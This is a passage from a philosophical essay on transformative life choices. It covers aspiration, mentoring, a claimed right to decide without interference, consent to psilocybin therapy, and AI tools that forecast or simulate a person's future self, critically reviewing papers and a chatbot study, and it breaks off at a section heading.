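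This partly solves a problem with acting for someone's later self, who can't ask for anything. Siavash has asked Nasrin to help him become a teacher, so she has instructions from his present self. Those instructions also limit what she may do. Callard says teachers usually assist with the learner's own work and can't do it for them. If Siavash tells Nasrin in July that he has seen enough and wants to stay in the city, she can ask him why, but she has no standing to hold him to an aim he has given up.

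### Whether the aspiration is real

Siavash might only like the idea of being a man who gave up his bonus for children. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, agrees with Callard that trying to value something is different from pretending to value it, but thinks the two can be hard to tell apart, even for the person doing it. A beginner at yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself she does. Her friends may wonder too, especially since people are under pressure to want certain things, such as being healthy.

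One possible test comes from Callard's contrast between two music students, whom Katsafanas names Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without understanding music, while Jane would reject any method that didn't also help her appreciate it. Nasrin could offer Siavash polished lesson plans that are sure to impress an inspector. It would be a good sign if he wanted to know why they work, and a bad sign if he used them and lost interest in the boy with the denominators.

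The test can mislead in both directions. An exhausted beginner may take the shortcut this week and still mean to learn, while someone who enjoys looking dedicated may refuse it because Nasrin is watching. Siavash's wish for her approval isn't a bad sign in itself, because Callard counts such a wish as a normal part of the early stages. Nasrin would learn more by watching whether he needs her approval less as the months pass. Thomason accepts that people may see more clearly with time, but thinks judging is much harder in the middle of the process, which is probably when Siavash will have to decide whether to resign.

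A mentor should also look for signs of enjoyment. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical discussion of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. If that were still true of Siavash after two terms, Shireen would have a reason to suggest that he stop. According to value-fulfillment theory, a value that never engages his feelings probably doesn't suit him.

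A deeper problem is that a sect also offers its recruits mentors, regular practice and a better self to live up to. Callard answers that nobody can aspire to something bad. She told Marshall that aspiring is a way of learning about value, and that people can't learn what isn't so. According to Thomason, Callard treats a would-be gangster as merely ambitious, because being a gangster has no value of its own to discover. But a helper who uses this answer to tell an aspirant from a recruit is relying on objective goods again. Thomason also worries that Callard's view of what is good could become too moralistic. Her example is Motörhead, whose singer said they would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The band could work at that by practicing and revising their songs, and Thomason thinks Callard's theory would be better if it could accommodate them.

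Hardly anyone doubts that teaching is worthwhile, so this problem matters less for Siavash than it would for someone drawn to a monastery or a political movement. Still, if Nasrin's school is short of math teachers, she has a motive for finding his aspiration genuine, so Shireen should suggest that he talk to someone who gains nothing either way.

### Changes that nobody worked for

Many people acquire new values without a year of practice. Parenthood seems to be a clear example, since Adam can't practice raising his own child before having one, and someone whose partner becomes pregnant unexpectedly may not have thought about being a parent at all.

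In Thomason's account of the book, Callard replies that people approach the decision to become parents gradually. They imagine having children, read about it, and watch other people's families to see what it would be like. They may at some point say "let's go for it", but that moment is part of a longer process and doesn't complete the change. Callard says that a sudden experience at a concert or in a church can also start a change, but people who later love music usually look back and think how little they understood at the time. Likewise, someone who happens to be in Osaka may become interested in its food, but developing a passion for it takes further work.

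She allows that an initial experience may sometimes be enough by itself. She also told Marshall that she believes nobody acquires a value entirely passively, but she left this claim out of the book because she didn't yet have an argument for it.

Her reply is persuasive about what happens after a birth. A father who feels little for his newborn may learn to love the child by feeding and carrying it for months, and it would be strange to say that the birth alone had changed him. Her reply does less to help Adam decide, because Siavash can stop after any lesson, while Adam has to make an irreversible choice when he still has only an inkling of what he is choosing.

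Thomason also questions how many changes fit Callard's description. She imagines starting to exercise early because she has no other time, and eventually finding that she has become a morning person and likes it, though she never set out to become one. Thomason suspects that academics, who tend to plan their lives, overestimate how often people change on purpose.

### What a trial can settle

How much Siavash can learn from his trial lessons depends partly on how long they last. After one dull week, he won't know whether teaching bores him or whether he hasn't yet learned what to look for. A year would give him time to learn, but it might also change him so much that he judged teaching by the values he was trying out. The longer the trial, therefore, the more it favors the values he may acquire over his present ones.

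Shireen can't remove this bias, but she can make it easier to see. Before the first lesson, she could ask Siavash to write down what he hopes to find and what would make him stop, then review the list with him at the end of each term. If he no longer cares about one of his conditions, he should be able to say what he has learned that makes it matter less. Fixed review dates would also keep him from continuing the trial without deciding to.

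Honest description, guided practice and room to commit can conflict. An honest friend would tell Siavash on the first day about marking books until midnight. A mentor might prefer to wait, since he can't yet see what makes the marking worthwhile. She can reasonably decide what he should work on first, but if she hides the drawbacks until he has resigned, she is recruiting him. Trials can also go on too long, because someone who always keeps a way out may never commit to anything. Once Siavash would learn little from another term of lessons, Shireen should stop arranging them and let him decide.

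Adam has to do things in a different order, because most of his practice at being a father will come after the birth. Before then, Charlie can describe fatherhood to him and give him room to commit. If Adam finds in the third week that he feels more tired than loving, Charlie can show him how to bathe the baby and tell him that it is too early to conclude he made a mistake.

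## The right to decide, and the limits it sets on advice and persuasion

Suppose that after several terms of trial lessons, Siavash tells Shireen he will resign from his city job in September. She thinks he is making a mistake and wants to argue him out of it, though she wouldn't lie to him or hide his letters. Akhlaghi thinks that even arguing with him can wrong him, although most people would call it the respectful way to disagree with a friend.

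### Permissions that depend on a forecast

Akhlaghi asks when people may interfere to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. He considers three answers that would let Shireen interfere for Siavash's own good:

1. She may interfere if teaching would change him for the worse, or leave him with less knowledge or understanding.
2. She may interfere if doing so is in his best interests.
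3. She may interfere if teaching has a lower expected value for him than staying.

Akhlaghi rejects all three because they require information that nobody has before Siavash starts teaching. Shireen might object that Siavash can't afford his tastes on a teacher's salary, but he might find a way to afford them or lose those tastes. Even if she knew how everything would turn out, she would still have to choose between his present interests and his later ones.

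Akhlaghi also rejects the conclusion that she should never interfere. He assumes that people act permissibly only if they have good reason to believe that the conditions making their action permissible are met. If the permissibility of interfering depended on how a transformative choice would turn out, nobody could have that reason, so nobody could permissibly interfere. But people plainly may stop someone who wants to find out what a killing spree is like, or a friend who wants to cut off their own body from the waist down. Akhlaghi concludes that permissibility must depend on something other than a prediction of how the choice will turn out.

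His claim about ignorance is too strong for some cases. Shireen has seen Siavash come home from a dozen trial lessons, so she has some evidence about whether he would like the work. But that evidence wouldn't help her decide whose interests to put first.

### A right to find out

Akhlaghi proposes that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to discover, through a transformative choice, who they will become. He calls this revelatory autonomy, after Paul's idea of revelation. Other people have a matching duty not to interfere unless something weightier overrides the right.

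The right to decide belongs to Siavash as he is when he chooses. If he becomes a teacher, he will have the same right, but only over the transformative choices he faces then. His present and future selves therefore can't make rival claims about this decision, and Shireen doesn't have to work out whose right she must respect.

Akhlaghi values self-making, and he doesn't rely on the idea that free choice is always valuable. Siavash can decide whether to find out how the classroom will change him, even though he can't control the change itself. Akhlaghi told the University of Cambridge that it is very important that people can see who they have become as the product of their own decisions. If Shireen pressured Siavash into staying, he would be less able to see himself that way, even if he later enjoyed his job.

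In the case of the would-be killer, the wrong done to the victims overrides the right, and in the other case, the friends' reasons to protect someone from gratuitous harm override it. Akhlaghi leaves open how strong the right is and what else could outweigh it.

His examples still suggest where Shireen should look for a good reason. Suppose Siavash pays for his mother's care and couldn't do so on a teacher's salary. His mother's claim on him doesn't depend on what teaching would feel like, or on whether his values before or after the change should count. Shireen would therefore have a better reason to raise it than to raise his taste for restaurants. Whether it outweighs his right to decide would depend on how much care his mother needs and who else could pay, and Akhlaghi doesn't say how to weigh them.

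### How an argument can interfere

Akhlaghi thinks that offering someone reasons respects their ability to reason but can still fail to respect their authorship of their own life, and he gives two ways this can happen. Many people would say instead that offering reasons can't violate anyone's right to decide, because it leaves the decision with them.

An adviser can go wrong by arguing too early or too forcefully. If Shireen produces a budget on the first evening that Siavash mentions teaching, he may spend the next month answering her objections before he has worked out what attracts him. An adviser can also claim knowledge she doesn't have. If Shireen says "You'd be miserable by Christmas," she is stating a prediction as fact, though she has no special knowledge of what teaching would be like for him.

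Akhlaghi takes the point about timing from the philosopher George Tsai. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader doesn't trust them to notice or weigh those reasons themselves. Even good reasons can then come across as an insult or an intrusion. A reply, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), accepts that persuasion can be objectionable in this way. It takes Tsai's objection to be that such persuasion undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that the persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will.

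The second explanation suggests an easy remedy, which is for Shireen to ask Siavash whether he wants to hear her case. If he does, she isn't acting against his will by making it. Tsai's worry about distrust could still apply, since Shireen might argue as though he couldn't work out simple things, such as his rent, for himself.

In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey ask whether arguments of every kind need consent. Once people understand a reason, it affects their beliefs in ways they can't directly control, and it may also affect their life projects or their sense of who they are. Asking first is easy for a friend, but it doesn't solve everything. Shireen can't tell Siavash what he is agreeing to hear without giving some of it away, and even "It's about your mother" would reveal much of her argument.

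### What Shireen may say

Akhlaghi doesn't want people to make these choices alone. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where he was a research fellow, he is urging caution about unsolicited advice. He told the university that it can be justifiable to give people facts they ask for and don't have. So if Siavash asks what a new teacher earns, Shireen can tell him.

A fact Siavash hasn't asked for is a harder case. Suppose he believes the school will pay for his training, and Shireen knows that it won't. She should surely tell him, because he would have less control over what he was choosing if he resigned on a false belief about money. It seems she should tell him even if she secretly hopes the news will stop him. But Akhlaghi asks about interfering *to try to prevent* a choice, and on that framing her hopes matter. The same sentence could then be harmless from a neutral colleague but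 need special justification from Shireen. It would be better to judge how she affects Siavash's thinking, including whether she also gives him the encouraging facts and leaves him time to consider them.

Her friendship with him also makes a difference. In *I Thought We Were Friends!*, Duncan (2025) describes Phelipé, who has been studying hard for a test and is thinking of going to a party the night before. He has recently resolved to put his education first and is eager to prove himself. His friend Alex lists the times he has stayed out too late and argues that he will probably do so again. Alex's reasons are good, but some readers will feel that something has gone wrong.

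Duncan looks to three features of friendship to explain that feeling: care, vulnerability and trust. Friends give extra weight to each other's opinions and may rely on each other for the confidence to take risks. They may also owe each other the benefit of the doubt despite contrary evidence, and being trusted can help someone live up to the trust. Duncan doesn't think the usual complaints about paternalism explain the feeling, because Phelipé has already had a chance to think the matter over, his plans are the kind of thing close friends discuss, and Alex isn't obviously trying to replace his judgment.

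Siavash can shrug it off if a colleague tells him that he won't be able to control a class, but if Shireen, his best friend, says it, he may conclude that the person who knows him best thinks he will fail. But friendship also gives her a reason to speak. Duncan observes that people often expect friends to tell them hard truths, and that friends may deserve blame for keeping quiet.

She could tell him plainly that she worries he would miss his friends at the office, and ask whether he has thought about it. If he says he has and wants to go ahead, she can leave it there. Raising the same worry every week would give him no new information and make resigning feel like a betrayal of her.

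The main objection to counting persuasion as interference is that it needn't reduce self-authorship. If Siavash hears the best case against teaching and still resigns, the decision is at least as much his own as before, and if the case convinces him to stay, he has still made the decision himself. Akhlaghi's examples show that early, forceful or falsely confident arguments can interfere with a person's thinking, but not that Shireen should keep a good argument to herself. The right Akhlaghi defends is more convincing as a limit on how friends argue than as a general presumption against arguing.

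### Too many choices and too few

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, don't think the right exists. They point out that Akhlaghi says little to support it beyond calling it highly plausible, and gives no independent argument for the duty that is supposed to follow from it.

They also argue that his account handles ignorance no better than its rivals. Akhlaghi permits interference with the friend who wants to cut off half their body, because the harm would be gratuitous. But to call the result a harm, the people interfering have to predict how the friend's life would go afterwards and judge it by some set of values. If they can know enough to do this, people may sometimes know enough in less extreme cases too. The strength of the right raises a similar problem, because it depends on how likely a choice is to change someone's core values, which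 also has to be predicted.

Their other main criticism is that the right covers the wrong set of choices. They think it covers too many, because no such right can hold for a wide range of transformative choices. Akhlaghi discusses a killer who, on Akhlaghi's account, has a right to discover who he would become by killing, though the wrong to his victims outweighs it. It is more natural to say that he never had that right.

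It also covers too few choices, because a right like this would hold for many that probably won't transform anyone. Suppose Siavash wants to leave his job at one bank for a job at another across the street. He would learn little about himself and his values would stay the same, but Shireen would still need a good reason to pester him out of it. The fact that it is his career seems enough to explain why.

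Akhlaghi could reply that the right he defends comes in degrees and is weak in cases like this one. But the more it covers ordinary choices, the more it looks like a general right to run one's own life, which is stronger when more is at stake.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald keep what they see as Akhlaghi's core insight, that interference in other people's transformative choices, including by rational persuasion, is much less likely to be justified than people usually suppose. But they think a new right obscures this. Shireen can accept their view and still conclude that her worry about his salary isn't enough to justify interfering. She would then look for whatever is wrong with interfering in this case, such as ignorance or pressure. If she had taught for ten years and watched his lessons, she would know more about how he might do and have a better reason to tell him what she thought.

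### A right to stay the same

Friends can also push someone toward a transformative choice. Suppose Nasrin, whose school needs math teachers, tells Siavash that he is wasting his life in the city and ought to resign. Akhlaghi asked only about stopping such a choice. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people also have a right to turn one down. He calls this self-affirmative autonomy, the right to affirm who one has been by deciding not to change.

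One of Silver's examples is Samuel, a strong 17-year-old student with enough credits to start university a year early. His parents may make him go to school, but Silver thinks they would wrong him by forcing him to skip his last year, even if he would end up happier. In another example, someone takes a job in a country with a very different culture and expects their spouse to come too. The more different the new life would be, the less appropriate this expectation seems. These cases might only show that people are entitled to finish what they have planned, but Silver replies that it would still seem wrong to impose such a change on a young adult with no other plans.

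When Silver writes of compelling people to change, he means it in a weak sense. In this sense, someone who steps firmly to the right on a footpath compels an oncoming walker to do the same, although the walker could refuse. He says he means no more by it than Akhlaghi means by interference, which includes rational persuasion. So Nasrin could infringe Siavash's right without threatening or lying to him.

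Like Akhlaghi, Silver bases the right he defends on self-authorship, but he gives it a more basic role. He thinks people need to have shaped their values over time for those values to be their own, rather than urges that happen to move them. So the right doesn't depend on how good someone's life is. Siavash would have it even if his career in finance had been a series of poor decisions. People can forfeit the right by wronging others, as a bully does, and Silver suggests that criminals may forfeit it too.

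Silver accepts that the right does little to protect people who have only just become autonomous, since they have hardly any self-made past to affirm. This is awkward for his account because Samuel, one of his clearest examples, is 17. If it would be wrong to push Samuel into university, that may be partly because he should have time to form his own values, which sounds more like Akhlaghi's reason than Silver's.

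The right Silver describes matters most when the person urging change appeals to morality. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, sometimes suggest that people should choose careers on ethical grounds. Silver thinks such a demand can be excessive even if the new career would make someone better off, because meeting it would mean giving up a right as well as bearing a burden. In his most extreme case, taken from *The Terminator*, a man from the future tells Sarah Connor that she must have a child because her son will be essential to humanity's survival. Silver thinks she perhaps ought to have the child, but he is less confident that anyone may demand it of her.

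Silver doesn't claim to settle how much morality can require. He acknowledges that someone who accepts strong duties to the poor could reply that a well-paid financier already takes part in harming them, and so has forfeited the right. He adds that people may owe it to themselves not to change on a whim, though changing for a good reason need not show a lack of self-respect.

Nasrin therefore needs more than the claim that Siavash would be happier to justify pressing him. She can tell him about the shortage of teachers and why she loves the work. If he says he likes his life as it is, she shouldn't treat that as an excuse he has to defend. The two rights limit Shireen and Nasrin equally, and Silver allows that these rights may be two sides of one right.

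Sometimes a person will change under either option. Ten more years in finance might change Siavash as much as ten years of teaching, though more gradually. In such cases, a right to decline change can't favor either option, so the case against pressure has to rest on the person's right to decide, whatever they choose.

### Treatments that may change a patient's values

Unlike a friend, who can often wait to be asked, a doctor has to tell patients what a reasonable person would want to know before treating them. Some treatments may change what the patient cares about.

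Smith and Sisti (2021) argue in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, requires a fuller discussion with patients than an ordinary antidepressant does. Doctors can explain an ordinary antidepressant in a few minutes, because most patients care mainly about its common and severe side effects. Researchers have given psilocybin alongside psychotherapy to people with depression, anxiety about terminal cancer, and addictions. Patients who benefit often describe losing their sense of self, feeling connected to everything, or meeting God, and some report lasting changes in outlook.

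Smith and Sisti want doctors to warn patients that their values and personality may change. An atheist who comes to believe in God may have adopted a value they would previously have rejected, and the change may strain their marriage. A religious patient might be troubled if a drug led them to see mystical experience as only chemistry. Smith and Sisti suggest telling patients that they may become more spiritual whatever they believe now, and that their families may find them different. The doctor would then ask whether the patient would find any of these changes difficult.

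Advance warning matters more in psilocybin therapy than in ordinary psychotherapy. Someone who dislikes how ordinary therapy is changing them can stop after a few sessions, but a single dose of psilocybin may change them in a day. Smith and Sisti would therefore spread the discussion over the existing preparatory sessions.

One objection is that the warning might weaken the treatment, since psilocybin may work partly by making people more suggestible. Smith and Sisti reply that doctors can't withhold information that matters to the decision. Some patients may not want a drug that opens them to beliefs they would otherwise reject. Another objection is that nobody can consent to an experience they can't imagine. Smith and Sisti reply that people validly agree to marry, move or start a new job even though they can't fully imagine what will follow.

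Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, doesn't think the comparison with marriage works, because a spouse isn't a professional with a duty of care toward a vulnerable person who knows much less. The first of two purposes Jacobs identifies for informed consent is to authorize the treatment, so that the doctor doesn't violate the patient's rights. People can authorize things they barely understand, such as a bet on a die with an unknown number of sides and an unknown prize. Medicine sets a higher standard, but Jacobs thinks patients can meet it after the kind of discussion that Smith and Sisti propose.

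The second purpose is to help patients choose a treatment that fits their values. Jacobs argues that they can't do this when the treatment may replace the values they are using to choose. He cites a trial of psilocybin for people who smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times. Many of those who managed to stop later described quitting, their reason for joining, as one of the least important effects of the study.

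Jacobs also reports an early analysis that pooled several psilocybin studies, in which 18 percent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said for the worse. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25 and 7 percent. These numbers would reassure many patients, but they have the same weakness as later gratitude for a friend's advice, because participants judged the changes after the drug had affected them. An atheist who had become a contented believer would probably report a change for the better, even if they would have refused the drug had they known this would happen.

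Those who think informed consent is possible can answer that patients don't need to imagine the experience to know that it suits their values. Someone whose depression has resisted every other treatment knows that they want to stop living as they do, and a doctor can tell them how often the drug helps. This is a good answer as far as the depression goes, but it is less convincing for a smoker whose life is otherwise going well. Even a depressed patient may want relief but dread a religious conversion, so the doctor can't infer from their wish for relief that they would accept a conversion.

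Jacobs seems right that no discussion can give patients a full view of who they might become. But he may expect too much of the second purpose. Patients can say which of their values they would be willing to risk, and can turn the treatment down if the risk to their faith or their marriage is too great. They would then be deciding by their own values, though not by comparing two lives. Jacobs doesn't conclude that doctors must refuse to offer the treatment, and he accepts that people can consent to exploring the unknown. Smith and Sisti also advise caution in judging the danger itself. Ethicists once feared that face transplants would damage patients' identities, but many now think those fears had little basis.

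Some therapists hold a patient's hand at frightening moments in the session, and Smith and Sisti ask what a therapist should do if the patient's wishes about this change under the drug. If a patient agreed beforehand but now refuses, the therapist must not touch them, even though the drug may have impaired their judgment. If a patient refused beforehand but now asks for a hand to hold, it may be right to offer one, ideally after a second therapist in the room has considered the request. Therapists can prepare for both cases by agreeing with the patient in advance on a few simple words or gestures.

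## AI forecasts and simulations of a future self

Many people now ask chatbots, as well as friends, about decisions like Siavash's. One in three American adults has used a chatbot for help with a career decision, according to a survey cited in Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65 percent of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Some users thought the advice they got was better than what their family or friends would have given, and 22 percent had felt manipulated.

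None of these figures measures how many people have asked a chatbot whether to have a child, and "help with a career decision" could mean anything from comparing two salaries to giving up law. Still, chatbots already help many people. They could be unusually good helpers if AI could provide knowledge of the person Adam would become, which Charlie can't.

### What a forecast would have to predict

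Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can't supply this knowledge because the right data don't exist. He sets aside the usual complaints about AI by assuming that it is unbiased and draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist.

With enough records, AI can estimate how likely an event is. Some courts use systems trained on the histories of past offenders to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend. Such a probability is easy to interpret. A similar system might estimate Siavash's chance of still being a teacher in five years.

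Predicting how much Siavash would value teaching is harder, because Pettigrew's problem of putting two selves on one scale applies to every person in the data. Even if a thousand teachers all rated their job a 9, he couldn't use that number without a way to match their scales to his, and Villiger thinks there is none.

Researchers could instead ask teachers to rate their work from "extremely disliked" to "extremely liked", and AI could predict the rating someone with Siavash's profile would give. Villiger points out that the steps between ratings may not be equal, that other people may mean something different by "liked", and that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value. These are good reasons not to use the ratings in an exact calculation, but they can still be informative. If nearly every former banker with Siavash's temperament had extremely disliked teaching, he should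 take that seriously.

Another approach is to ignore values and infer preferences from what people choose, as Netflix does when it recommends films. Villiger thinks this fails for transformative choices because people make them without knowing which option is better for them. Even if people similar to Adam usually have children, that wouldn't show that having them was the better choice.

A recommender system can also improve its accuracy by changing what its users like. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, so someone who keeps getting recommendations for thrillers may come to enjoy them. If an app predicted that Siavash would love teaching and then showed him inspiring stories about teachers for six months, he might come to fit the prediction.

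### The patient preference predictor

Villiger's main example comes from medicine. When patients can't make their own decisions, a relative often has to work out what they would have wanted. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a systematic review in which these stand-ins got patients' end-of-life preferences wrong in a third or more of cases.

Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor (P3), which would use surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex, to estimate what a patient would want. Critics objected that the estimate would not draw on the patient's own reasons. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalized version, the P4, which would be a language model further trained on data about the individual,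 such as emails, interviews and health records.

In one example Earp and colleagues quote, a P4 predicts that a patient called John wouldn't want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate with his family. It cites as its reason a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. John's family could then decide how much weight to give an email that old.

No full P4 exists yet, but other researchers have built an early prototype using somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6 percent, and they report that it did at least as well as relatives typically do. The prototype predicted people's answers to hypothetical questions about treatment, but not how they would feel about the treatment after living with the result. That is less of a problem for John, because the aim is to follow the values he had when he could last decide for himself, than it is for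 Adam, who wants to know about values he doesn't have yet.

Villiger considers whether a P4 could help with that too, since major medical decisions are often transformative. The system could not predict how much Adam would value being a father from only his messages, his diary, the baby videos he watches and the photos he takes of his friends' babies. It would also need a generalization drawn from other people, such as "the more baby videos people watch, the more they value parenthood". Adam's data would only help identify which of those people he resembles.

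The system could use a generalization about Adam alone, perhaps that he has always got more out of the options he wrote about more warmly. That pattern would reflect his own values, but it would come from choices about things like holidays and flats. If the value of parenthood is hidden from people who haven't experienced it, Villiger sees no reason to think that Adam's warm words about it would predict how much he would value it.

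Villiger concludes that a prediction can draw on how other people value fatherhood or on how Adam values other outcomes, but not on how Adam himself values fatherhood. He also asks what Adam should do if the two kinds of evidence disagree.

This shows that a P4 would have no special access to Adam's future and that "personalized" overstates what it offers, but not that its predictions would be wrong. A doctor who uses a blood test to predict a patient's response to a drug also relies on what happened to other people, and the prediction is still about that patient. Villiger considers this reply and grants, for the sake of argument, that the predictions are accurate. Adam still wouldn't know whether the predicted value was value for him as he is now or for the person he would become.

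### Talking to a simulated parent

AI might also predict how Adam's values would change, and even simulate his future self. Villiger imagines a language model trained on Adam's personal data and then altered to represent the effects of fatherhood. Adam could chat with it, and his future self might come to feel less like a stranger.

But the model would never have been a parent. Villiger asks why talking to it should work better than talking to an actual parent who used to be a lot like Adam. He adds that parenthood is especially hard to simulate because its effects depend on the child. A simulated father of an easy baby could be a poor guide to life with a child who needs constant care.

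Finally, Villiger argues that no amount of data can settle how much Adam's later values should count, even if it yields an accurate forecast.

### Digital life models

Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues are more hopeful in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (2026). They describe a technology that doesn't exist yet and argue that, if it worked, it would help people make transformative choices more rationally and authentically.

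A digital life model would have three parts. The first is a simulation of Adam's mind, built from data about him. The second is a model of his world that combines general findings, such as how values tend to change after certain experiences, with his own circumstances, such as his relationship, career options and nearby services. The third part runs the other two together, perhaps hundreds of times, and in each run the simulated Adam and his world change in response to each other. In one run, the baby sleeps badly and the theater company closes within a year. In another, Adam's partner works part-time and he keeps directing.

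The system would then group similar runs into a few possible lives and give a rough likelihood for each. It would describe each life as the Adam living it would see it, judged by the values he had acquired. Adam could then consider whether he recognized those values as a development of his own. Register and colleagues describe someone who foresees being happy in a cult but already rejects its values. They contrast this person with someone who has treatment-resistant depression and is considering a carefully controlled psychedelic experience, and they think the second person may have good reason to accept the risk of changing.

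In one study they cite as evidence that such a system may be possible, language models built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers with 85 percent accuracy, about as consistently as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Other studies predicted survey responses, treatment preferences and personality traits. All of these results concern people as they already are, so they support the first part of the proposal much more than the third, which requires predicting how a new life would change someone.

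The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Villiger asks whether AI could make a transformative choice rational by the standards of decision theory. Register and colleagues ask whether it could improve on statistics, other people's accounts and unaided imagination, all of which have faults. Adam might learn something useful from a simulation even if it couldn't determine what he should do. For example, he might realize that his plans for fatherhood all depended on his partner earning more.

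Register and colleagues think the simulated father's account would be closer to first-person testimony than anything Adam can get now. Villiger disagrees, and seems right that a real parent's account is better evidence, because the parent is reporting something that happened. But Adam may not know any parents who used to be like him. A system that could find some and introduce them to him might help him more than one that wrote a speech from his future self.

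### The risks its supporters concede

Register and colleagues concede that digital life models may never be very accurate. Small early differences can lead to different lives, and some important influences, such as a profound spiritual experience, may be almost impossible to model. People also react to predictions. If Siavash heard that he would probably give up teaching within two years, he might stop trying after a bad term, or stay for ten years to prove the forecast wrong.

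Register and colleagues think relationships are harder to forecast than career changes because the outcome depends on at least two people. So they suggest starting with careers and education, where better data exist and the risks are easier to manage, which would make Siavash a better early user than Adam. They count parenthood among the choices with enough general data to work from, but their doubts about relationships seem to apply to it too, since so much depends on a partner and on a child the parents haven't met yet.

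Other risks would remain even if the forecasts improved. A vivid story can persuade people even when it is wrong, and people might treat these systems as "life gurus" before anyone had checked their record. Some users might take a likely future as settled and stop thinking about what they could change. The system would need very private data, and a company that controlled it could steer people toward choices that served the company. Training data tend to reflect conventional lives, so the system might favor a steady career and a family over less common paths.

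Existing chatbots may already have a related problem. Science News describes preliminary research in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big, and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and focus on short-term stability. Some of that caution is sensible, because a failed risk does more harm to people without savings. But if Siavash, a banker, and a bus driver both wanted to teach, a chatbot might encourage Siavash and warn the bus driver, regardless of what either of them valued.

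Register and colleagues recommend that the system emphasize uncertainty, set out trade-offs without deciding between them, and remind users that their choices affect what happens. To protect privacy, people could run an open model on their own computers. Register and colleagues consider development by large companies the riskiest way for these systems to emerge, but think it will probably happen without organized efforts of this kind.

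### How anyone could check a forecast

When a good weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 percent of such days, so one dry day doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Register and colleagues would judge digital life models the same way, over many forecasts. But forecasts about parenthood take years to check, and the system may have changed completely by then.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest first testing these models on how people react to smaller events, such as exam results or job application outcomes. These tests could quickly expose a bad system. Passing them would be weaker evidence that a system could predict the effects of parenthood, because a disappointing exam result rarely changes what someone cares about.

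Even an accurate forecast may not help Adam choose if both of his options are self-endorsing, a problem Wilkinson and colleagues discuss as "self-reinforcing preferences". A system could correctly predict both that he would be glad to have a child if he had one and that he would be glad not to have one if he didn't. He would need to see both predictions to avoid mistaking one of them for advice.

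Acting on a forecast can also make it false. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a seriously ill girl in Britain who refused a heart transplant. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. If a system had predicted this and her doctors had used the prediction to justify operating against her will, she might have remained opposed and resented the operation. Wilkinson and colleagues think that being allowed to refuse may have given her the space to reconsider.

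Hannah's later gladness also doesn't show what she would have chosen at the time if she had been fully able to decide. And when one option is fatal, there may be no later view to consult. If she had died without the transplant, nobody could have asked her older self whether she had been right to refuse.

### An experiment with simulated future selves

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people talk to simulations of themselves 30 years older. They recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who each named an important decision they were unsure about and two options. Education accounted for 37 percent of the decisions, careers for 26 percent and relocating for 17 percent. Only six people named a decision about relationships or family.

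Participants said which option they were leaning toward and described the career, family, finances and way of life they hoped to have in 30 years. They also supplied a photo and a voice recording. The system aged and animated the photo and cloned the voice. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the older self's "memories" of having chosen a particular option. Participants then talked with this simulated older self for about seven to ten minutes.

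The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of four groups that met simulated selves. One group met a self who had chosen A, another met a self who had chosen B, and a third met both. The fourth group met both and also a self who had chosen C, an option the system had invented. For someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming an engineer, C might be becoming a professor of bioengineering. People in the control group thought about their decision in their usual way and clicked a button when ready to move on.

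Afterwards, everyone named their preferred option again. They also answered questions about how conflicted, confident and in control they felt, whether they intended to follow through, and how connected they felt to their future self.

| Simulated selves | People in group | What they chose afterwards | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | 18.4% switched to A | 8.1% |
| B only | 39 | 15.4% switched to B | 5.3% |
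| A and B | 38 | 34.2% switched to A or B | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | 40 | 20.0% chose C | 2.7% |

The first two results are weak. The difference in the A group amounts to about four people, and neither result met the usual standard for statistical significance, although the abstract describes the effect as significant. The paper also gives the control group's rate of switching to B as 5.3 percent in one place and 2.7 percent in another. The results for two and three simulated selves did meet the standard and are better evidence that these conversations can change what people say they will do.

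The result for option C is the most striking, but it comes from eight of 40 people, compared with one of 37 in the control group. The comparison also favored the simulations because, according to Science News, researchers only asked the control group whether they would choose a path they hadn't previously considered, while the others got a specific suggestion based on their goals. A careers adviser who suggested teaching engineering might have done just as well. The decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that he wished the control group had talked to a real person, and that the appeal of option C might be partly its novelty.

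The simulated selves didn't clearly improve how people felt about deciding. The control group also came to feel more connected to their future selves, and changes in conflict and sense of control didn't differ significantly between groups. Participants said they valued the older self's reasoning and sense of purpose more than its realistic appearance. If they're right, a written conversation might provide most of the benefit, without a cloned voice or an aged face.

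### Only happy futures

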